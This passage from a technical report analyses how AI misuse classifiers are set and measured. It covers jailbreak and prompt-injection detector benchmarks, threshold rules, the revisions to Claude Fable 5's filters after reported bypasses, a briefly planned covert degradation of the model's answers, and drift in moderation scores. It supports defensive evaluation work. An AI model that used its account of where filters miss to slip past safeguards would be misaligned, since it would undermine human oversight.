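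The researchers report that LightGBM confidently cleared 2,307 attacks, or 72%. That number seems to include every attack the first two stages missed. Mamba later caught 397 of those, so LightGBM can't have cleared them, and the share of confident misses is at most 60%. Either way, the operator wouldn't find the confidently cleared attacks among the escalated prompts and would have to look for them in a random sample of the prompts LightGBM had cleared.

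The text patterns lowered F1 on familiar jailbreaks. LightGBM alone scored 0.968, but putting the patterns in front of it reduced the score to 0.909, and adding Mamba raised it only to 0.911. The patterns decided 18% of prompts, and no later stage could reverse those decisions. If the patterns only block, as their description suggests, the drop implies at least 400 additional false alarms among 2,756 harmless prompts. They caught only one of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. The patterns made the pipeline faster, but it would have been more accurate without them.

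Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, set the escalation threshold of another two-stage cascade more carefully, using separate validation data to minimise errors, with an extra penalty for false positives and a limit on average latency. The first stage classifies a prompt itself if it is at least 70% confident in either answer. In a live test of 130 prompts, the first stage classified 123, and the cascade raised no false alarms.

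But the cascade took 41.6 milliseconds on average, while its stronger detector alone took 21.8. Majhi and colleagues' pipeline was also slower than Mamba alone. In both cases the first stage ran on cheaper hardware but took longer than the second. Such a cascade can save money or free up specialised chips, but users wait longer.

In Chen's larger test, false positives depended heavily on the kind of prompt. The stronger detector originally flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions about laws and compliance, many of which mentioned crimes. After training on similar questions, it flagged one. The result is encouraging, but one error in 238 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 2.3%.

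### Specialised detectors and general models

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 detectors from 17 developers, up from 28 detectors in an earlier conference version. They measured recall, false positives, latency and cost, although they did not run every test on every detector. Some of the detectors were specialised ones trained to recognise harm or attacks, and the rest were prompted general-purpose language models.

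| Task and detector | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plain harmful prompts* | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| *Jailbreaks* | | | | |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 s |
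| *Prompt injection* | | | | |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

The best specialised detectors and the best large general models caught about the same share of plain harmful prompts, and the specialised detectors were typically about five times faster. An operator who mainly expects such prompts therefore has little reason to use a large general model.

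General models did better on jailbreaks because specialised detectors often reacted to a jailbreak's form rather than the request inside it. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, but it flagged harmless requests in jailbreak form almost as often as harmful ones. A flag from it multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by less than 1.2, compared with nearly 6 for GPT-5.2. Blocking every prompt that looks like a jailbreak does little harm if hardly any innocent users write such prompts, but a service for fiction writers might block many legitimate requests.

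Prompt injection means planting text intended to override a model's instructions. Two specialised detectors clearly did best on this test, but the comparison was not quite equal because the general models were instructed to check whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection.

Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 had lower rates of both than GPT-5.2, so it may simply have a higher threshold for flagging. Without a score to adjust, an operator can't easily tell whether a model has become better at separating harmful from harmless prompts. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and several successors since.

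### How settings change the ranking

Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. In strict mode, controversial prompts count as harmful, and its recall on plain harmful prompts is 94.9%, the highest of 24 detectors. In loose mode, its recall would be 82.3%, which would rank it 17th. A leaderboard that lists only the detector's name therefore leaves out the mode, which can greatly change its rank.

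Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, so switching to loose mode could not lower the false positive rate in this test. Loose mode presumably exists because strict mode flags some harmless prompts, but Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts. Zero flags in 300 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, which is 13 times the 0.1% refusal budget that Anthropic set on WildChat. The test is therefore useful for ruling out detectors with far too many false alarms, but not for choosing among good ones for a filter that must stay near that budget.

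An average also hides weaknesses on particular types of harm. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of plain harmful prompts overall, including 99% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. An operator should therefore compare recall on the harms its own filter has to stop.

Costs vary even more with the serving setup. Running Qwen3Guard on one prompt at a time costs about 13 cents per thousand prompts, while processing hundreds together on a different chip costs about 0.4 cents. In their conference abstract, Waibl and colleagues described specialised detectors as roughly ten times cheaper for content moderation. They dropped that figure from the revised paper and concluded that the serving setup affects cost more than the type of detector does.

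Test prompts can favour a particular detector. In an early run, a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other detectors, on a set that included prompts written by another Mistral model. After the researchers had a different model rewrite those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%.

### Best F1, Youden and zero misses

These studies use different rules to choose a threshold, and the rules place very different values on a false alarm. With F1, lowering the threshold to catch one more harmful prompt improves the score if it adds fewer than

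2 / F1 − 1

false alarms. When F1 is 0.97, that is about one false alarm per catch, whatever the test set contains.

A threshold chosen on the test set can suit real traffic poorly, because harmful exchanges are much rarer there. In the Jev test, one false alarm among 250 harmless prompts is 0.4 percentage points of false positive rate, and one catch among 720 harmful prompts is 0.14 points of recall. In the running example of 1,000,000 exchanges with 100 harmful ones, 0.4 points are about 4,000 false alarms and 0.14 points are 0.14 catches. A threshold change that adds one false alarm per extra catch on the test set would therefore add about 30,000 per extra catch in this traffic.

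| Rule | False alarms accepted for one more catch, at a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| Best F1, test set 97% harmful | about 330,000 |
| Best F1, Jev test set (74% harmful) | about 30,000 |
| Youden's J | about 10,000 |
| Google's weights | about 1,000 |
| Best F1 on the traffic itself, starting from detector A | about 14 |
| No misses in the sample | no limit |

The first row describes Majhi and colleagues' test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. They point out that a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.985 on this set. Mamba had 0.981, and its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. When attacks outnumber harmless prompts by this much, F1 can't distinguish a good detector from one that flags everything. Detector A from the running example would have an F1 of 0.89 on the Jev test set and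 0.14 on the example's traffic, even though its recall and false positive rate would be the same on both.

Youden's J avoids this dependence because it uses only rates, which stay the same if someone doubles the number of harmful prompts in the test. But it doesn't account for the base rate, so it gives the same threshold whether one exchange in ten is harmful or one in a million. It is therefore reasonable only if harmful and harmless exchanges are about equally common and errors on both are equally bad.

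The zero-miss rule, which Kezins and colleagues compared with Youden's J, sets the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful example in a sample. They chose both thresholds for their three classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

| Classifier built on | False alarms at Youden threshold, of 100 | False alarms at zero-miss threshold, of 100 | Zero-miss threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful examples |
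|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 59 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 25 | 83 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

In the running example, even the classifier with only three false alarms would interrupt about 30,000 users, and the BERT classifier would interrupt 590,000. The rule also failed to produce the perfect recall it was meant to guarantee. At its zero-miss threshold, each classifier missed at least one of the 10,000 harmful examples in the larger set.

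If an operator sets a filter's threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful examples, a new harmful example from the same source has a one in 101 chance of scoring below it and being missed. The average miss rate is therefore about 1%, or roughly 100 misses in 10,000. With 95% confidence, zero misses in 100 examples shows only that the true miss rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmful examples without a miss.

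Collecting more examples makes the estimate more reliable, but under the zero-miss rule it can only lower the threshold. One mislabelled or very unusual example is enough to make the threshold far too low. With all 10,000 examples, the Llama classifier's threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.003, which would probably flag far more harmless text. Allowing a small, fixed share of misses in a large sample avoids this problem, because no single example then determines the threshold.

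## Claude Fable 5's filters after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters deliberately set to flag many harmless requests. It revised the filters several times over the next six months, after user complaints and a report that researchers had bypassed them. In its announcements, Anthropic gave a good deal of information about how often the filters fired but much less about how many harmful requests they missed.

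### A strict setting for an early release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers, and released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's launch page describes three of these classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's outputs to train a competing model). Its *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth for work on developing frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filter uses Anthropic's two-stage design, with a probe and a larger classifier.

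The conversation usually continues after a flag. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Developers who call Fable from their own programs get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The same classifier can therefore be much more disruptive in one product than in another.

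Anthropic said that the settings were stricter than ideal and that it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It later estimated that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus. It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects.

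### Sessions and requests

That 5% can't be compared directly with the rates for Anthropic's earlier filters, which count exchanges. If a session has n requests and the filter flags each one independently with probability q, then

share of sessions with a flag = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging 5% of requests if each session has one request, 0.5% if it has ten, and 0.05% if it has a hundred. The last figure equals the flag rate of Anthropic's weapons filter in its shadow deployment. Without knowing the length of a typical session, nobody can tell whether Fable's filters flagged requests about as often as that filter or many times more often.

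Flags also cluster. A biologist may send ten requests in a row that the filter would flag, while a novelist sends none. For a given rate of flagged requests, clustering lowers the rate of flagged sessions, because several flags fall in the same session.

Fallback makes the counting harder still, because one flagged request can also move later requests to the weaker model. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. For developers who turn on fallbacks, later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If 50 out of 1,000 ten-request sessions fall back once, at a random point, and then stay on Opus, the filter has flagged 50 of 10,000 requests, or 0.5%, but Opus has answered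 about 275, or 2.75%. The number of flagged requests is the right count for tuning a threshold, but the number of answers from the weaker model is a better measure of what users lose.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per turn. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%, after an average of 27 turns. If every turn had the same chance of being flagged, that chance would be about 3.7%. The early turns may well have been harmless preparation, such as reading code, and according to the launch page, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyber tasks. But 99% recall on long attacks doesn't guarantee the same recall on short ones. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's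 harmful single requests, though the model's own refusals may partly explain that result.

Long harmless sessions also give a filter many chances to raise a false alarm. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model does by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus.

### Complaints and a test on exam questions

Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, asked Fable on launch day to plan rewriting a program in another programming language. The program estimates gene activity from sequencing data. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that the filter immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Opus models had already helped Patro with several similar rewrites.

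The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that nearly every session on the account of Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher at the Gates Foundation, switched to Opus at the first message, even when that message was "Hello". One possible explanation is that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and files, so biology content in those can trigger the switch when the user has only sent a greeting.

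Anecdotes like these can't establish how common false alarms were. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test from June, took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fable's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8, the control, answered all of them.

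| Subject | Blocked by Fable's filters, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus answered everything under the same conditions, so the blocks came from Fable's filters, not a fault in the test. The zeros also show that whatever text Claude Code adds to a request didn't set off the filters by itself.

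The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. Eight subjects like philosophy would have given 0%. The result is also compatible with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, if few sessions involve biology or chemistry.

With only 15 questions per subject, the test gives imprecise estimates of how often the filter blocks each one. If it blocked all 15, the true rate could be as low as 78%, and if it blocked none, the true rate could be as high as 22%. The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two rates were equal. The high rate on ordinary biology is much more certain, and it matches what Anthropic said it had set the filter to do. Because the filter wasn't malfunctioning when it blocked these harmless questions, the remedy was to change what the classifier looked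 for.

The zero for computer security applies to exam questions about concepts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models, saw nearly 100% refusals on its own biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Outsiders can measure false alarms on particular kinds of question this way, but they need to know the mix of real traffic to estimate an overall rate. Tests made up of harmless questions also can't measure recall.

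### Hidden and visible safeguards

At launch, the safeguard on AI development worked differently from the others. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would make Fable less effective at AI development requests without telling the user. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adding small trained adjustments to its weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much higher within those organisations. If they sent 1% of all traffic, for example, the safeguard would interfere with 3% of their requests.

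Researchers protested, and Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

There is a trade-off between making a safeguard visible and keeping false alarms low. When a filter visibly refuses requests, people probing it can learn which ones it stops. The operator therefore needs a margin around the restricted content, and most of what falls in that margin is harmless. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so it can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms.

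Each of those false alarms is more damaging, though. A user who unknowingly receives degraded work may rely on it and has no reason to try another model or complain, so the operator loses a source of evidence about its errors. Outsiders would also have found it very hard to check the 0.03% estimate, whereas anyone could count the visible blocks in the exam-question test. A low false positive rate does not by itself justify hiding a safeguard if nobody affected can point out the mistakes.

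### How the action changes the threshold

An operator should keep lowering a threshold as long as each additional catch is worth the additional false alarms. The largest number of false alarms worth accepting for one more catch is

harm that the action prevents / cost of one false alarm

If blocking justifies up to 1,000 false alarms per extra catch, roughly what Google's weights imply in the running example, then a fallback that inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much and prevents nine-tenths as much harm justifies up to 9,000. The best threshold is therefore lower with the fallback, even though the classifier is the same.

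Terminal-Bench results give a rough estimate of how much a fallback lowers performance. The model scored 88.0% without safeguards and 84.3% with them, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If the 3.7-point loss came entirely from the 20.9% of trials that fell back, the average score on those trials fell by about 18 points. A block that ended the trial would have lowered it by about 88 points, so by this estimate a fallback reduces the score about a fifth as much as a block. The reduction could be much smaller, since replacing the model's average score with Opus 4.8's would lose only about 5 points, and chance could explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

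How much harm a fallback prevents depends on what the weaker model can do. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Falling back to Opus on requests like these therefore prevents very little harm and justifies few false alarms.

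Anthropic nevertheless trained a new cyber classifier before restoring Fable on 1 July. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is recall against that one technique, so it is weak evidence of recall against others.

Anthropic defends such blocks as part of a "safety margin", meaning probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then unlocks only these requests, while more dangerous ones stay blocked. That protection is a good reason to flag some requests that are harmless in themselves. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The right size depends on how far jailbreaks typically get past the filter, which is harder to measure than false alarms.

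The best threshold also differs between products. A threshold that suits an app with automatic fallback is too low for a developer whose program receives only a refusal. In the exam-question test, each block appeared as an error, which could halt a larger automated job. An operator can set a higher threshold for products that block flagged requests, or make fallback the default everywhere.

### A narrower biology filter

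On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in testing the classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. With the new classifier, Fable could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

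Retraining can reduce false alarms without the loss of recall that a higher threshold usually brings, but the fallback rate can't show whether it did. Suppose that, in the running example, the old classifier flagged 20,000 of the 1,000,000 exchanges, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones, and the new one flags 3,000. The fallback rate falls by 85% whether those 3,000 include 99 harmful exchanges or only 50.

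Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Recall figures for both classifiers on the same harmful exchanges would be much stronger evidence.

Because the old filter was so broad, most harmful exchanges that the new classifier misses should be among the 17,000 that only the old one flagged. Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false positives, so it could run both classifiers on the same traffic and have experts review a sample of the exchanges where they disagree. Such a review could reveal a large drop in recall but would miss a small one. If the number of harmful exchanges caught had fallen from 99 to 50, a random 1,000 of those 17,000 exchanges would contain about three harmful ones. If it had fallen only to 95, the sample would probably contain none.

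Replay also avoids a problem with live rates, which change when the users change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a model-routing company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Biology fallbacks would go down if biologists stopped using Fable, even if the filter hadn't improved, and might go up if a better filter brought them back.

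### Charging for blocked requests

Since September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It applies only in categories that Anthropic says have few false positives.

| Category | What happens in the apps | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
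| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Request blocked | Yes |

The fallback model is also a setting, and a weaker one prevents more harm but gives harmless users worse answers. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and category according to the model's capability, which probably explains why cyber requests go to the older Opus.

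At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked prompt of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents, and 200,000 such prompts would cost $40,000. Most users can ignore a single mistaken charge, but repeated ones may become expensive. Anthropic warns that prompts asking for a "reasoning" field in the output often trigger the reasoning-extraction filter. A developer whose template includes such a field could pay for every blocked request until someone removes the field.

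On its help page for developers, Anthropic justifies the choice of categories by their "low volumes of false positives", while on the page for app users it says they have the lowest false positive rates. Neither measure shows what share of the charged requests were harmful (the filter's precision). The hidden version of the filter for AI development was once estimated to flag 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. If the filter flagged that share, both the volume and the rate of false positives would be low even if all 300 requests were harmless.

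Biology's place on the list is surprising, since every block in the exam-question test was in biology, chemistry or medicine. The August revision partly explains it, as does Anthropic's definition of a false positive as a flag on content that it doesn't intend to restrict. Anthropic does intend to restrict dual-use research, so a vaccine researcher's blocked question about virology counts as a correct flag even though the question was harmless.

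### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite its wider safety margin. This is possible if the new classifiers are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. According to Axios, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

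Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it again shares its underlying model with a less restricted Mythos version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. The 55% figure doesn't measure recall or resistance to jailbreaks, so it can't confirm that the safeguards are equally strong.

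The successive reductions measure different things, so multiplying them doesn't give a total reduction since June. The 85% is the drop in biology fallbacks, the 60% is the drop in cyber interventions per session for some users, and the 55% is the drop in blocked requests. Even with Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

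Three weeks after Fable 5.2 launched, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

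This is consistent with the claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as before. However, each miss can do more damage when the model is more capable, even if recall stays the same. In June, Anthropic addressed that risk by setting strict filters and sending the extra false alarms to Opus. Once the ROC curve flattens, stricter thresholds add little recall, so a more capable model needs a better classifier.

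## When a score changes its meaning: moderation services and threshold drift

Anthropic retuned Fable 5's filters on purpose, but a threshold's error rates can also change when the operator has changed nothing. Threshold drift is a change over time in the recall or false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Operators who use another company's detector are especially exposed, because that company can replace the model that produces the scores.

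### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI offers developers a free service that scores text and images for 13 categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. For each category it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. Developers who want a stricter or more lenient filter can ignore the flag and set their own threshold on the score.

OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom rules built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It made a large change in September 2024, when it introduced a model based on GPT-4o to succeed text-moderation-007. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages.

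Developers can't use that figure to decide what to do with an existing threshold. OpenAI measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks examples and would stay the same if every score were halved. The new model could therefore rank text much better than the old one and still flag far more or far less of it at a threshold of 0.7. OpenAI also recalibrated the scores to match the probability of a violation, so old thresholds are likely to be wrong.

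OpenAI promised that scores would be much more consistent across future versions. Developers may not have been able to check this yet. OpenAI's June fact sheet, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), still describes the version released in September 2024.

Researchers have prompted different versions of OpenAI's general models to moderate Reddit comments and measured the differences. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared two releases of GPT-3.5, and *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared two releases of GPT-4o.

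| Model | Releases compared | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March and June 2023 | 63% to 40% | 75% to 83% |
| GPT-4o | May and August 2024 | 56% to 45% | 74% to 76% |

The August release of GPT-4o missed 2,166 comments that the May release had caught. The published figures imply that the false positive rate also fell, from about 20% to 14%, so the update acted mostly like a higher threshold. Because the model gave no score to set a threshold on, an operator could undo the change only by rewriting the prompt and testing the result.

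### Perspective's unannounced updates

Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without keeping a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version.

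In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with it before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). At the usual threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts flagged as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or from 22% to 12% of the total. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The toxicity labels came from Perspective itself, so the drop could mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both.

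The updates also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by how often Perspective rated their output as toxic. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

A Perspective score can also mislead when the model stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 is a correct probability for that dataset, it means odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where one comment in 100 is toxic, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 to 1 to 11, or 8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the general correction as a shift in log-odds:

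corrected logit = logit + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the base rate behind the original scores and π′ is the current one. The correction adds the same amount to every logit, so it changes what the scores mean but not their order.

### What each cause changes

Detector updates are only one cause of drift, and the others leave different traces in an operator's measurements.

| Cause | What moves | What stays the same |
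|---|---|---|
| The detector changes | Scores, and usually recall, false positive rate and flag rate | The exchanges and their labels |
| The protected model changes | A probe's scores, and the responses that output detectors read | A text classifier's scores on the same text |
| Harmful exchanges become more or less common | Precision and flag rate | Recall and false positive rate |
| Harmless users ask about other things | False positive rate and flag rate | Recall |
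| Attackers adapt | Recall | False positive rate, and nearly all of the flag rate |
| The written policy changes | Labels, and so recall, false positive rate and precision | Scores and flag rate |

When the protected model changes, retraining the probe on the same examples may not restore its recall. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on several open models to detect attacks. On a collection of attacks absent from the training data, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Those two models differ far more than successive versions of one model usually do, so the result warns of a possible loss of recall but doesn't estimate its size after a typical update.

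Attackers' adaptation is the hardest cause to notice. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In the running example of 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the same rise would remove only about five flags. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so deliberate adaptation to it could be faster. Harmless users also adapt, by rewording blocked questions or leaving.

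A policy change can turn a detector's correct decisions into errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a detector whose own policy covers four types of harm, against labels from six collections with broader policies. It missed 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because its developers did not intend it to flag some of them. An operator that broadens its policy without retraining its detector creates the same mismatch. But retraining can make a detector lose earlier abilities as it learns new rules, according to a survey of moderation systems, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026).

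### What resetting a threshold restores

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 80% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 10,000 false blocks a day. An update then raises the false positive rate to 0.5% at the same threshold, and false blocks rise to 50,000. The operator sees the higher flag rate and raises the threshold until the detector again flags 0.1% of harmless requests.

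This may also restore recall, depending on how the update changed the scores of harmful requests. The table uses the bell-curve model from earlier in the report.

| Situation | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | False blocks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 800 | 10,000 |
| Update raises all scores equally, old threshold | 910 | 50,000 |
| Update raises all scores equally, threshold reset | 800 | 10,000 |
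| Update raises only harmless scores, old threshold | 800 | 50,000 |
| Update raises only harmless scores, threshold reset | 630 | 10,000 |

After the reset, the filter flags about 10,800 requests a day in the first case and 10,630 in the second. Ordinary daily variation would hide that difference, even though the filter lets through 170 more harmful requests a day in the second case. Only a test on known harmful requests can tell the two cases apart.

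Real updates also change how items rank. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of the proposals in the older version's top 30% dropped out of the newer version's top 30%. Some of that turnover comes from randomness in the models' answers. Rescaling the scores can correct the average but can't restore the old order.

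A newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals it judged. No threshold can then flag a chosen small percentage of them, because moving it past that score adds or removes nearly all the proposals at once. The model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone reading a few of its answers might not have noticed the fault. Judging proposals is a different task from detecting harm, but a detector that prompts a language model to score text could fail in the same way.

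### How many examples a threshold needs

A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless examples produces about 10 flags on a set of 10,000. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At 10 million requests a day, that is between about 5,000 and 18,000 false blocks daily.

A sample of this size would reveal the jump to 0.5%, since about 50 examples would then score above the threshold. A smaller rise could easily go unnoticed. If the true rate went from 0.1% to 0.15%, the service would block 5,000 more harmless requests a day, but the expected number of flags in the sample would rise only from 10 to 15. Chance alone produces 15 or more flags about one time in 12 when the true rate is still 0.1%.

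The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of flags. To know the rate to within a tenth of its value, an operator needs nearly 400 flags, and so nearly 400,000 harmless examples. Recent traffic can supply them, since almost all of it is harmless. Reviewers then need to check only the few hundred exchanges that score above the threshold and remove the harmful ones from the count.

Harmful examples are much scarcer than harmless ones. If a detector catches 80 of 100 harmful examples, its true recall could be from 71% to 87%. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a fall to 63% but not a fall to 75%. With 1,000 examples, the margin narrows to about 2.5 points either way.

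### Testing on collections left out of training

These margins account only for chance variation in the sample, and they assume the sample resembles production traffic. When Anthropic set thresholds on WildChat, its system refused a smaller share of production traffic than planned. Google's attention probe did well on short prompts but failed on very long ones.

Fomin measured how much detectors lose on unfamiliar sources, using 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts. For each collection, Fomin trained a probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. The main measure was AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they didn't. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

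For six collections, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on official test examples with its accuracy when it was trained without that collection. The loss ranged from 1 to 25 points.

A likely reason is that probes partly learn to recognise a prompt's source. A separate classifier could identify the source collection from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. Many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to classify their prompts. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five collections that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, so source recognition doesn't explain the whole drop. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best recovered 0.7 points.

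At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of one harmless collection, Dolly, and 17.4% of another, emails from Enron. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the collection. If a service began to process users' email, its false positive rate could therefore multiply without any change to the detector.

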